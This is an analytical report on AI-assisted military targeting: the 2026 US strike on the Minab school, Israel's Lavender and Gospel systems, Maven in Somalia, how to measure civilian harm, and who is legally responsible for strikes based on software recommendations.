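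The system has to save what the reviewer's screen showed at the time, because a commander's decision is legally judged on the information reasonably available when he made it. Staff usually correct a database entry after a bad strike, so an investigator who opens it a month later may see "family home" where the reviewer saw "command post". If a language model summarised the evidence, the force has to keep the summary word for word, since the model may write a different one if it is run again.

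With these records, an investigator can rerun the case. The first step is to load the original data into the original version of the system and check that it makes the same recommendation. The investigator can then change one item at a time. If the recommendation disappears when a current image replaces an old one, the age of the image mattered. This works only if the force keeps old versions. Maven's users switched from one company's model to several others within months, so the model needed may be gone by the time a late inquiry starts.

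Viewing times can show that a check was too short, but not that it was thorough. Nobody can check a file properly in 20 seconds, but a file that was open for 12 minutes may have had the reader's attention for only two. The investigator should also look at how staff treated other files. If they dismissed the same alert on all 300 files, the problem is the practice of the whole headquarters. If they dismissed it only once, the investigator should start with the person who did so.

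### How the Minab school stayed on the target list

The US strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab on 28 February 2026 is the best-documented recent case, although most public information about the American side comes from anonymous officials.

The school stood on the same block as buildings of the Revolutionary Guards' navy and had once been part of their base. Satellite images reviewed by The New York Times (2026) show that it was fenced off from the base at some point between 2013 and 2016. The watchtowers near the building disappeared, three public entrances opened, and a sports field and blue and pink walls appeared. The school also had a website, described in The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, and Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings.

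An analyst noticed the changes in 2019. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a *Los Angeles Times* investigation, reports that the analyst recorded them in a digital tool with no link to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database, which dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years late. A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the people developing targets did not know the building was a school.

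The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps the military develop targets, sent Central Command data on the building with a code that marked it as a military target. Officers there used that data to create the strike coordinates. When the agency's data is old, intelligence officers are supposed to check it against newer satellite imagery.

According to The Decoder, the imagery used was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, when the fence, entrances and playground were already there, so its age cannot be the whole explanation. Either nobody looked at it closely or somebody looked and did not recognise a school.

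Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials repeatedly ignored them for "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that, according to one source, a separate surveillance tool had also detected the changes, but its findings never reached the database.

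The no-strike list should have been another safeguard. Wes Bryant, who assessed civilian harm at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center, told the Associated Press that staff knew the list was out of date. He said Hegseth's cuts to the center stopped its work on updating the list.

Less is public about the approval. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports from former military leaders that the base would have been a deliberate target, chosen in advance and open to scrutiny by military lawyers. Reviewers would normally have looked at it again in the last 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If something had seemed odd, they could have asked for computer vision software to compare old and new images, but it is unclear whether anyone did. US doctrine also provides for vetting, an optional formal check of the intelligence behind a target. It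 is unclear whether Central Command requested it, though a former senior intelligence official told the *Los Angeles Times* that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

Several of these checks relied on the same database entry, so each could repeat the entry's error. The 2019 note and the school's website did not depend on that entry, and either would have corrected the error.

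### The strike and the death toll

Saturday 28 February was a school day in Iran. Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 am, and when the news reached Minab, teachers phoned and asked parents to collect their children. One father came for his ten-year-old son and offered two younger relatives a lift, but they declined because their own father was coming. The explosions began ten minutes after the father and son drove away.

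The weapon was almost certainly the Tomahawk, a cruise missile that US warships launch. Just Security notes that the United States is the only country in the conflict known to operate it, and that video shows one hitting the naval site next to the school. Reports differ on how many hit the school. Bloomberg reported two on the school and its grounds, Just Security describes a sequence of three strikes, and the Associated Press could not verify a figure. The New York Times concluded that a precision strike had damaged the building, which suggests that the missiles hit the coordinates they were given.

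The death tolls also differ.

| Source | Reported dead |
|---|---|
| Airwars | 157 identified by name (123 children and 34 adults), with a possible total of up to 168 |
| UN human rights chief Volker Türk, March | 168 pupils, teachers and others |
| Iranian officials, quoted by The New York Times | At least 175 |
| Iranian state media, quoted by The New Arab | 182 (168 children and 14 teachers) |

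Türk's figure comes from a statement released by OHCHR (2026), the UN human rights office. Some sources give 168 as the total, and others give it as the number of children. Airwars has the strongest evidence because it spent months matching names to identities. All the children it named were 13 or younger. Its count of 157 is best read as a minimum because Iran had shut down the internet, kept most foreign journalists out and published no list of names. Human Rights Watch (2026) matched some names from early unofficial lists to the labels on body bags and caskets, so those lists were at least partly accurate.

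### Human error or overreliance on AI

Officials and former officials have explained the strike in different ways.

| Account | Sources | Main cause | Role of software |
|---|---|---|---|
| The New York Times, 11 March | US officials and people briefed on the preliminary inquiry | Old data that nobody double-checked | New technology was unlikely to be the cause |
| Albergotti, 18 March | Former military officials and people familiar with the campaign | Analysts who missed the school or failed to record it | AI would probably have avoided the error |
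| CNN, July | Three anonymous sources | Officials who ignored warnings | Software raised the alerts |
| Bloomberg, September | Officials involved in the inquiry | Old intelligence, staff cuts and overreliance on AI | Some staff expected Maven to flag stale data, and it did not |

*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) gives a fuller summary of the Bloomberg report. It appeared in a partisan newsletter, and its headline overstates the article, which presents AI as one of three causes. A summary in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, *Bloomberg* (2026), also lists outdated intelligence, late imagery and excessive trust in AI. According to Erfan, Central Command's civilian-harm team had shrunk from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm official reviewed the site.

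The March and September accounts are compatible. In March, officials were considering whether new technology had produced the mistake. It seems it had not, because the wrong code came from an old database. The September reporting was about whether people had checked less because they were relying on software. So an old human error could have gone uncorrected because staff expected the software to catch it.

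The accounts from CNN and Bloomberg are harder to reconcile, because one describes alerts that people ignored and the other describes an alert that never came. They may refer to different tools, or the alerts may have covered only the age of the data, while staff expected Maven to detect contradictions within it. A log of the alerts on this file would show whether any appeared, and therefore whether the force needs to stop people from dismissing them or needs better software.

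Albergotti's claim that AI would probably have avoided the error is plausible but untested. Software that compares images might have detected the fence, and an internet search might have found the school. But more than 30 Iranian schools share its name, so the search would have had to match the location as well. Someone would also have had to run these checks. If such a check was available and took only minutes, it was probably a feasible precaution.

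Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, it added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers missed. The update suggests that such an automatic check was technically possible in February, and that nobody had required one. It does not prove that the earlier version was defective, because a supplier can improve a product that already met its specification.

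To show that overreliance caused the strike, investigators would have to show that somebody would have checked this file properly if Maven had not existed. What "some" staff expected is weak evidence unless those people handled the file. Speed may have mattered more, because at a slower pace the headquarters might not have reached Minab on the first day. However, the Guards' navy was a top target and might have been near the front of any list.

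The same kind of mistake has happened without AI. Before the 1999 strike on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, the CIA used outdated maps and wrongly identified the building as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site, and the bombing killed three people. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because staff were spread thin. Targeting software lets a headquarters act on many more outdated database entries in a day.

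The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran, an independent body that investigates rights violations, expressed deep shock at the strike in a statement quoted by TimesLIVE (2026) on 4 March. It said that most of the victims appeared to be girls aged seven to 12. Erfan writes that the UN has since found the strike probably meets the legal definition of a war crime. Such a finding depends on what the attackers knew and what they should have checked, so it could be right whether or not software contributed.

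### The unpublished Pentagon inquiry

The military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit, according to the Associated Press's source. President Trump nevertheless blamed Iran, and said in late June that he did not think the United States was responsible. By contrast, within a month of the Kabul strike in August 2021, the Pentagon had accepted responsibility and given details.

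Investigators sent their findings to Central Command in April. An official said the process had taken longer since then because the failures went back years and involved several layers, according to a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent. As of early July, the Pentagon had not requested a review from the DIA, which had supplied the target code, although failures of that scope could justify a longer investigation. On 13 July, Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026) reported that senators led by Kirsten Gillibrand had demanded the findings within a week. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relays Bloomberg's October account that Hegseth's advisers had told staff the report would stay closed until after the midterm elections on 3 November at the earliest, although it had been nearly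 finished for months. As of early December, the Pentagon did not appear to have published the report.

Several important facts therefore remain unknown:

- who approved the target, and whether that person saw any alert
- whether Maven nominated or ranked the building, or only displayed an entry that was already on the list
- which version of Maven the staff used, and whether a language model summarised the file
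- whether anyone requested vetting or a comparison of images
- whether the DIA held newer information that it did not send
- how many other targets that day rested on equally old data

The last of these matters most for future strikes. The Minab file is unlikely to be the only one of the first day's 1,000 or so targets that was based on old data. The Pentagon could check a random sample of 100 targets against current imagery and local records. If all 100 matched their files, probably fewer than 3% of all entries would be wrong, which would still allow for up to 30 wrong targets. If five were wrong, the best estimate would be about 50 wrong targets across the whole list.

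### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

Evidence about Israel's systems comes mainly from people who used them. The April 2024 report on Lavender, published by *+972 Magazine* and the Hebrew-language site *Local Call*, is based on accounts by six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had served during the war in Gaza and were directly involved in using AI to generate targets. They also described Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), a system that recommended buildings as targets.

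The best on-the-record evidence about Gospel concerns how fast it produces targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli general staff, said in 2023 that the military used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that with the new system it produced 100 a day and attacked half of them.

| What the officers alleged | The Israeli military's reply |
|---|---|
| Lavender marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants | It is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack |
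| A check of several hundred cases found about 10% wrong | The military does not use AI to identify militants or predict who is one |
| Officers spent about 20 seconds on some targets | Analysts must examine every target independently |
| Commanders accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for a junior militant, and sometimes more than 100 for a senior one | The military assesses each strike and does not attack when the expected harm is excessive |

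Both sides may be accurate about review times, because the military described its procedures and the officers described what people did. An order to examine every target independently does not show that anyone had time to do so. They disagree more directly about what Lavender does. A tool that rates how likely people are to be militants does predict who is one, even if the military classes it as a database, so either the officers or the military must be wrong about what it calculated.

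A *New York Times* investigation in December 2024 gave some support to the alleged casualty limits. It described an order from the first day of the war that let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian deaths in a strike. The military acknowledged to the newspaper that its rules had changed after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, but said its forces kept to the law.

If the sample behind the 10% figure contained 300 people and 30 were wrongly listed, the true share was probably between 7% and 14%. Ten per cent of 37,000 would be 3,700 people wrongly listed, but not 3,700 wrongly attacked, because the military did not attack everyone on the list. The check measured whether people had links to Hamas, which do not always make someone a lawful target. One source said that the developers had trained the system partly on employees of the Hamas-run internal security ministry, whom he did not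 regard as militants. If the checkers counted such employees as correct results, the share of people who were not lawful targets would be higher than 10%.

System logs would settle much of this, because they would record how long each file was open, its score and whether the reviewer consulted anything else. At 20 seconds each, a single officer could get through all 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour shifts. If the logs showed that pace, it would be very hard to argue that the officer had independently examined each name. Without the logs, six consistent accounts are good evidence that rushed approvals happened, but they can't establish how common those approvals were.

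### Somalia before and after Maven

Individual accounts can't show whether AI raises or lowers civilian harm overall. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an Airwars investigation published with The Intercept on 18 November, examines that question for an earlier war, in Somalia. It draws on Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, which reports that the US military introduced Maven's detection software at the country's Baledogle airbase in December 2017. The models had been trained on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia. Colin Carroll, who led the integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than the better-known wars.

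Shabibi found that civilian harm increased after the software was introduced, and found no evidence that the software had reduced harm. The number of strikes that used Maven's algorithms is still classified, so the study can compare periods but can't compare strikes that used the software with strikes that didn't. Comparing periods can hide a real effect, because if only a fifth of strikes used Maven and it doubled the harm in those, average harm per strike would rise by just 20%.

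Other changes could explain an increase. In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump designated parts of Somalia an area of active hostilities. This relaxed an earlier policy under which US forces needed near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. If the "before" period includes months under the stricter policy, the comparison mixes the effect of the software with that of the new rules. A fairer baseline would be April to November 2017, but eight months is a short period for such rare events.

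US Africa Command also counted more strikes in Somalia each year, with 35 in 2017, 47 in 2018 and 63 in 2019. Even if the risk to civilians per strike had stayed the same, expected civilian deaths would have risen by about a third in the first year after Maven's arrival and by 80% after two years. AI may have contributed to the extra strikes by finding targets that people would have missed, but the looser rules could equally explain them.

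Reporting may also have changed. Africa Command first acknowledged killing civilians in Somalia in April 2019, after an Amnesty International investigation. If outsiders were examining strikes more closely by then, they would have found a larger share of the deaths.

The study is therefore much better evidence against the claim that AI made strikes safer than for the claim that AI made them more dangerous. Those who say that AI makes targeting more precise have to show a benefit, and the Somalia study doesn't show one. Public data on the software's accuracy don't support their claim either. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data from 2024 in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, and less than 30% of the time in conditions such as bad weather, compared with 84% overall for human analysts. But those figures only measure object recognition, and analysts who check the software's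 suggestions might do better than either alone.

Shabibi also describes a strike in which AI clearly played a part. In October 2019, US special forces were raiding the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria. Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men, and a third, Barakat, lost his right arm. Barakat later said that they were farm workers driving home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim of civilian harm and never released the results of a second review.

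If Barakat's account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and the mistake was about who was inside. A test of the software's accuracy would count the detection as a success, but without it the commander would probably not have attacked. Investigators who look only for software errors would miss this contribution, so they also need to ask what people would have done without the software.

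### What would measure the effect on civilians

Cases like Minab and Barisha can show how a failure happened, but not how often AI prevents such failures. When software keeps a school off a target list, there is no damage and usually no inquiry. A force that wants credit for such cases has to record each strike it cancelled because of a software warning, and check afterwards whether the warning was right.

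It also has to choose a measure before looking at the results, because different measures can support opposite conclusions. Suppose a force strikes four times as often after introducing AI.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 100 | 400 |
| Strikes on the wrong target | 10 | 20 |
| Share on the wrong target | 10% | 5% |
| Civilians killed | 50 | 100 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.5 | 0.25 |

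Each strike has become safer, with the risk falling from 10% to 5%, but the number of civilians killed has doubled from 50 to 100. The supplier and a critic can therefore each cite an accurate figure to support their case. AI has probably saved lives if the 300 extra strikes only brought forward attacks that would have happened anyway, but it has caused more deaths if they were additional and did little to shorten the war.

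Death counts must come from outside the targeting system. A force that relies on its own initial assessments will miss many deaths, as the coalition did in Iraq, especially where it never sends anyone to look. It is better to investigate a random sample of strikes, including those that drew no complaint, using witnesses and local records where possible. The investigators should not know which strikes used AI until they have reached their findings.

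A force could separate the effect of AI from that of new rules by introducing the software at some headquarters months before others and keeping the rules of engagement the same at all of them. If harm per strike fell only at the headquarters using the software, that would be strong evidence that the software helped. The force could also test teams with and without the software on files with known answers, which would not risk anyone's life.

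Small campaigns have too few strikes to show whether AI reduces the share that hit the wrong target. If that share is 5% without AI and AI halves it, investigators would need about 900 strikes with AI and 900 without for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Somalia had 47 strikes in the year after Maven arrived. The Iran campaign, with 13,000 targets, is large enough for the comparison if the Pentagon recorded which targets software had proposed and investigators can reach the sites.

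## Who is responsible when compliance is only probable

Suppose a commander approves 1,000 strikes on the advice of software that picks an unlawful target one time in ten, about the error rate officers reported for Israel's Lavender. Each target is 90% likely to be lawful, so each strike would pass Norway's test of "more likely than not". But the commander should expect about 100 unlawful targets. If the errors are independent, there is a 95% chance that the number is between 81 and 119, and practically no chance that it is zero.

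Nobody can identify the 100 unlawful targets in advance. Most rules on attack apply to each attack separately, whereas the near certainty that some targets are unlawful applies only to the whole set. Even in a small set, the chance that at least one target was unlawful is high, reaching 90% after 22 approvals and 99% after 44.

The idea of an honest mistake also fits this case badly. A soldier who shoots a man after mistaking his crutch for a rifle acts on a false belief. The commander correctly believes that each target is 90% likely to be lawful, so when one of the strikes kills a family, the deaths result from a risk he knowingly took. The legal question is whether he was allowed to take that risk, and the answer differs between the law of state responsibility, criminal law and military discipline.

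### State responsibility

The general rules are in the Articles on State Responsibility, which the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, adopted in 2001. They are not a treaty, but courts treat many of them as customary law. A state is responsible if conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations.

Soldiers and intelligence agencies are organs of the state, so the state is responsible for what they do in that capacity, even if they exceed their orders. A company's engineer who runs software in a headquarters is not an organ, but the state is also responsible for the engineer's conduct if it instructs, directs or controls that work. Using AI does not remove this responsibility. *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* argues that a state always remains responsible for the effects of an autonomous weapon, because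 a commander has to authorise its use in accordance with the law.

The Articles contain no general requirement of intent or negligence, so whether anyone's state of mind matters depends on the rule. Genocide requires a particular intent, but whether an attacker met the duty to verify a target depends on what the attacker did and what was feasible.

Lawyers disagree about whether an honest and reasonable mistake breaches the rule of distinction. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* starts from an objective duty, under which the target must actually be a military objective. It adds that the United States qualifies this duty by accepting a reasonable, good-faith belief as enough. Under the test in a separate Just Security commentary, whether any mistake breaks the law depends on whether it was reasonable in the circumstances.

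The argument for the reasonableness test is that people can decide only on the information they have. If a breach depended on facts nobody could have discovered, a careful attacker could do nothing more to comply. The argument for the objective test is that state responsibility is largely about who bears the loss. A family whose house is hit by a reasonable mistake loses as much as any other family whose house is hit. The reasonableness test fits the way the law judges commanders, but it leaves that family without a legal claim.

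About 100 of the 1,000 strikes breach distinction under the objective test. There might be no breaches under the reasonableness test if the force took every feasible precaution. If it skipped a feasible check, it breached the duty to verify each time it did so, even when the target turned out to be lawful, so the number of breaches could be far higher than 100.

States often pay for harm without settling whether they are legally responsible for it. Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice after the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for the Iranian victims, without accepting legal liability. Kumar (2026) points out in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?* that such voluntary payments admit no wrongdoing and are not intended to meet the international standard for reparation.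 A state that has broken the law owes full reparation, which can include rehabilitation as well as money.

### Intent, knowledge and a known error rate

Only people can be guilty of war crimes, and a conviction requires proof of a mental element. Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, requires both intent and knowledge unless another provision sets a different standard. A person intends a consequence if he means to cause it or is aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". He has knowledge if he is aware that a circumstance exists or that a consequence will occur in the ordinary course of events. In the Lubanga appeal of 2014, the court's judges interpreted "will occur" as requiring virtual certainty.

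The most relevant crimes in the Statute are intentionally directing attacks against civilians and against civilian objects. A 10% risk on any one strike is far below virtual certainty, and the commander was trying to hit the enemy. If a court looks at each strike separately, he is not guilty of either crime.

A prosecutor could instead point to the total. A shopkeeper who sells 1,000 bottles of water, knowing that 100 contain poison, cannot defend himself by saying that each bottle was 90% likely to be safe. A killer can be guilty without knowing who the victims will be. But statistical knowledge is common in lawful activities too. In *Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed* (2012), the legal scholar Kenneth Simons discusses builders who know that a large enough project will probably cost some worker's life. He argues that acting with such knowledge is usually less blameworthy than acting with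 the knowledge that a particular person will die.

The shopkeeper and the builder both know that people will die. They differ in whether the activity is worth the risk and in what they did to reduce it. So the total shows that the commander knew civilians would be hit, but not that he was wrong to continue. The Statute also requires proof that he directed an attack against civilians, which the total doesn't provide. A known error rate of 10%, spread evenly over all the targets, is therefore probably not enough to convict him under Article 30.

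The result can change if the errors are concentrated. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 recommendations concern policemen and 80 of those are wrong, while only 20 of the other 900 are wrong. The overall error rate is still 10%. But a commander who has seen the breakdown and approves the strikes on policemen knows that each strike is 80% likely to be unlawful. That may fall short of virtual certainty, but he would find it difficult to say that he was aiming at fighters.

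Customary law may be wider. Additional Protocol I makes certain attacks grave breaches when committed "wilfully". In 2003, when the Yugoslavia tribunal convicted Stanislav Galić, who had commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo, it held that "wilfully" covers recklessness but not mere negligence. A reckless person is not certain of a result but accepts that it may happen. Kumar cites other support for this reading, including the Red Cross study of customary law and the tribunal's 1998 Delalić judgment, but acknowledges that not all experts agree. In US military law, "willfully" generally means deliberately.

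If recklessness is enough for a conviction, a known error rate is strong evidence that the commander was aware of the risk. The prosecutor still has to show that taking it was unjustifiable. Suppose there are 1,000 targets, and another half-hour of checking on each would cut the error rate from 10% to 3%. The checking would take 500 hours and reduce the number of wrong strikes from about 100 to about 30. A commander who refuses it when the targets are buildings that will still be there next week has probably been reckless, but the case against him is weak if they are launchers about to fire on a town.

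The law lets a commander accept foreseen civilian deaths as collateral damage from an attack on a military objective, as long as they are not excessive. A defence lawyer might argue that the 100 wrong strikes were also foreseen and should be treated the same way, but a strike on the wrong house brings no military advantage, and the success of 900 other strikes does not make that house a lawful target. The argument is stronger when applied to the commander's decision, because each strike had a 90% chance of bringing a military advantage when he approved it. That helps a commander who had already done every feasible check, but does little for one who skipped them.

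All these tests depend on awareness, which gives commanders a reason not to measure the error rate. An officer who orders a check and finds that 10% of the names are wrong has created evidence against himself, whereas without the check he could say that he trusted the software. Some national courts treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but Article 30 does not mention it.

### Command responsibility and dereliction of duty

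Article 28 of the Rome Statute partly addresses that problem by making superiors liable for crimes they failed to prevent or punish. The test for convicting civilian superiors is stricter than the one for military commanders.

| | Military commander, or person effectively acting as one | Other superior |
|---|---|---|
| Relationship | Effective command and control, or effective authority and control, over the forces | Effective authority and control over the subordinates |
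| Mental element | Knew or, owing to the circumstances at the time, should have known of the crimes | Knew, or consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated the crimes |
| Subject of the crimes | No separate requirement | Activities within the superior's effective responsibility and control |
| Failure | Did not take all necessary and reasonable measures within his or her power to prevent or repress the crimes, or to refer them for investigation and prosecution | The same |

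In both cases, the subordinates must have been committing crimes or about to commit them, and the crimes must result from the superior's failure to exercise proper control. A defence minister who gives operational orders may count as a person effectively acting as a military commander, so being a civilian does not guarantee that the stricter test applies.

"Should have known" is a negligence standard, and it would fit a general who never asked how often the software was wrong. But the general is liable only for failing to stop a crime, and a software error is not a crime. Suppose analysts approve each target after 20 seconds. If they realise that they are taking unjustifiable risks with civilian lives, and the court accepts recklessness as enough for guilt, they may be guilty of war crimes and the general may be liable too. If they honestly trust the software, they have committed no crime,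 so the general is not liable under Article 28, even if the general was much more careless than they were.

Military discipline can punish careless target approval without proof that anyone intended to hit civilians. Article 92(3) of the US Uniform Code of Military Justice makes dereliction of duty an offence. Prosecutors must prove that the accused had a duty, knew or reasonably should have known about it, and wilfully or negligently failed to perform it. A commander who had to verify each target but approved 1,000 without checking any of them could be guilty even if every target turned out to be lawful.

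Dereliction of duty carries fairly light penalties. Under the 2019 *Manual for Courts-Martial*, the maximum is 18 months' confinement if negligent dereliction causes death, or two years if the dereliction was wilful. The offence normally applies only to service members, so it generally does not cover civilian analysts or a contractor's engineers, although they may have made the decisive mistake.

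In practice, the US military has tended to use milder measures. In 2015, its aircraft destroyed a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan record in *Mistakes in War* (2024) that the military disciplined 16 service members but concluded that nobody had committed a war crime. According to Kumar, the investigation found that some personnel had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. The military argued that the term "war crimes" was typically reserved for intentional acts.

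### The legal assessment of Minab

The strike on the school in Minab is almost certainly attributable to the United States. Dominican Republic Post's *United Nations says US may have committed war crimes in Iran* (2026), a reprint of an Al Jazeera explainer, reports that Admiral Brad Cooper said in May that preliminary findings "correlated" the strike with US forces. Attribution does not depend on whether the Defense Intelligence Agency or Central Command made the decisive error, because both are organs of the same state. For the same reason, it is harder for the United States to rely on the targeting staff's ignorance, since another American analyst had recorded the changes to the building in 2019.

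Commentators agree more about precautions than about distinction. Opinio Juris' *The Iranian School Strike* (2026) doubts that the attackers breached distinction if they believed in good faith that the building was part of the base, but considers it almost certain that they breached the duty to take precautions. *When Intelligence Fails* finds that the attack breached distinction on its face and that the failure to keep the intelligence current was a separate violation.

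The Just Security commentary on mistakes is more cautious. It responds to a letter in which more than 100 international lawyers called the strike a likely violation, and a possible war crime if those responsible were reckless. The commentary argues that it would take a more extensive inquiry to decide whether relying on the old intelligence was unreasonable. Later reports of ignored alerts have strengthened the case against the United States. Unless the Pentagon can show that looking at a recent image was impracticable, it breached the duty to verify.

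It is less clear whether anyone committed a war crime. On 17 September 2026, the UN fact-finding mission on Iran reported "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed one. The mission regarded the failure to update the databases and confirm the target as worse than negligence, according to a Reuters report carried by Geo News, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026).

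| | Just Security | UN mission |
|---|---|---|
| Crime considered | Intentionally directing an attack against a civilian object | Launching an indiscriminate attack that kills or injures civilians or damages civilian objects |
| Mental element | Intent and knowledge | Recklessness |
| View of the facts | Nobody in the targeting chain appears to have known that the building was a school | The United States was aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object |
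| Standard | Whether a prosecution could succeed | Reasonable grounds to believe |
| Conclusion | A war crime is unlikely on the known facts | There are reasonable grounds to find one |

Part of the disagreement is about which law to apply. The Rome Statute does not list launching an indiscriminate attack as a separate crime, so the mission's finding has to rest on customary law, where good authority supports treating recklessness as enough. The United States could therefore have breached customary law through the acts of people who would be acquitted under Article 30 of the Statute.

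The two analyses also differ on what the Americans knew. *When Intelligence Fails* predates the reports of ignored alerts. The mission inferred awareness of the risk, but neither the United States nor Israel gave it access to personnel or answered its questions, so it attributed that awareness to "the US" as a whole. This works for state responsibility, but a criminal court would need at least one person who both was aware of the risk and took part in the attack. The analyst who noticed the school in 2019 did not order the strike, and the officers who ordered it may never have seen the analyst's note.

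The mission's choice of crime is also open to question. YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026) quotes the mission's finding that the school building was "the intended point of impact". *The Iranian School Strike* accepts that the attack could count as indiscriminate, but notes that lawyers normally use the term for attackers who are indifferent to what they hit. A missile aimed at one building looks more like an attack on the wrong target. Arab News' *UN report says Israeli airstrike on Iran prison is a war crime* reports that the same mission had accused Israel of intentionally attacking a civilian object when it bombed Tehran's Evin prison in 2025. The mission did not accuse the United States of that crime over Minab, perhaps because the evidence pointed to a mistake about what the building was.

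*The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (Opinio Juris, 2026) disputes the UN fact-finding mission's reasoning, although the writer has no doubt that the United States and Israel have both committed war crimes during the conflict. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have said more to make a convincing case. In November, Amann and Dannenbaum (2026) published a further analysis of US accountability, *The United States' Missile Strike on Minab Elementary School Part II*.

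Marta Bo takes a position closer to the mission's in the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026). Bo accepts that failing to take precautions is not in itself a war crime, but argues that a gross failure to verify can be evidence of intent or recklessness. Bo thinks the failure at Minab was so apparent that it would be hard to argue that the targeting staff did not at least consciously accept the risk. This inference is too quick, because although the playground is obvious in a recent image, an officer who never opened one may have been negligent without being reckless.

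If the alert log shows that an officer saw a warning about the file's age and dismissed it to save time, recklessness becomes a serious possibility. Recklessness is much harder to prove if the warning never appeared. Even with a dismissed warning, the prosecutor would also need to show that the officer knew how risky old files were. For example, if the officer knew that one old file in 20 was wrong, dismissing warnings on 300 of them would mean accepting about 15 wrong targets.

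*When Intelligence Fails* also doubts that commanders could be liable under Article 28, which it reads as requiring that they knew of the violation or consciously disregarded clear information. That test applies to civilian superiors. Military commanders are liable if they should have known, which would be easier to prove at Minab. The lower standard does not help a prosecutor much, however, because the prosecutor must still find a subordinate who committed a crime.

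Just Security regards dereliction of duty as the more realistic charge, if investigators can tie the failure to a particular person. But the Uniform Code usually allows five years to bring charges, so it is probably too late to charge anyone for failing to update the database in 2019. The people most exposed to charges are uniformed officers who dismissed an alert or skipped an image check in early 2026. Some may have been junior staff with hundreds of files to get through. The officials who cut the number of people checking for civilian harm are much less exposed, because a staffing decision rarely breaches a specific military duty.

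It is also unclear who would bring a case. The UN mission cannot, according to CNA's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026). Neither the United States nor Iran is a party to the Rome Statute, so the International Criminal Court would ordinarily need Iran to accept its jurisdiction or the Security Council to refer the case, and the United States could veto a referral. The Pentagon's inquiry is administrative, and Kumar doubts that it will even consider war crimes, partly because the Uniform Code contains no specific war crimes offences. Prosecutors have to use general offences such as murder, which fit badly with a bombing that staff planned from a faulty file.

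### Developers and suppliers

The International Criminal Court can try a company's executives and engineers, but not the company. Under Article 25 of the Rome Statute, a person is liable for aiding a crime only if they act "for the purpose of facilitating" it. A supplier who wants to sell software and hopes it hits the right targets has no such purpose. The Yugoslavia tribunal applied a lower standard under customary law: a person is liable if they know their help assists the crime and that help has a substantial effect on it.

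Courts have convicted suppliers of assisting their customers' crimes. In 1946 a British military court convicted two executives whose firm had supplied the poison gas Zyklon B to concentration camps, knowing that the SS used it to kill prisoners. In 2005 a Dutch court convicted the businessman Frans van Anraat of complicity in war crimes for selling Iraq chemicals that it used to make mustard gas. In both cases the customers used the product to commit deliberate crimes. A software company that knows its system is wrong one time in ten is in a different position, because its customer may have committed no crime for the company to assist. If the company learned that the customer was attacking everyone on the system's list without review, and kept tuning the system for that use, its position would be much closer to that of the convicted suppliers.

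Victims' families can try to sue, but US law gives military suppliers strong defences. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), relatives of people killed on the Iranian airliner sued the government and companies that helped build the combat system on the Vincennes. A federal appeals court rejected both claims. Congress has kept the government's immunity for claims arising from wartime combat activities, and the court held that the same policy barred claims against the companies. Claims over targeting software would face the same obstacle.

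Suppliers have another defence under *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a Supreme Court case about a Marine who drowned when his helicopter crashed. A supplier can escape liability for a defective design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

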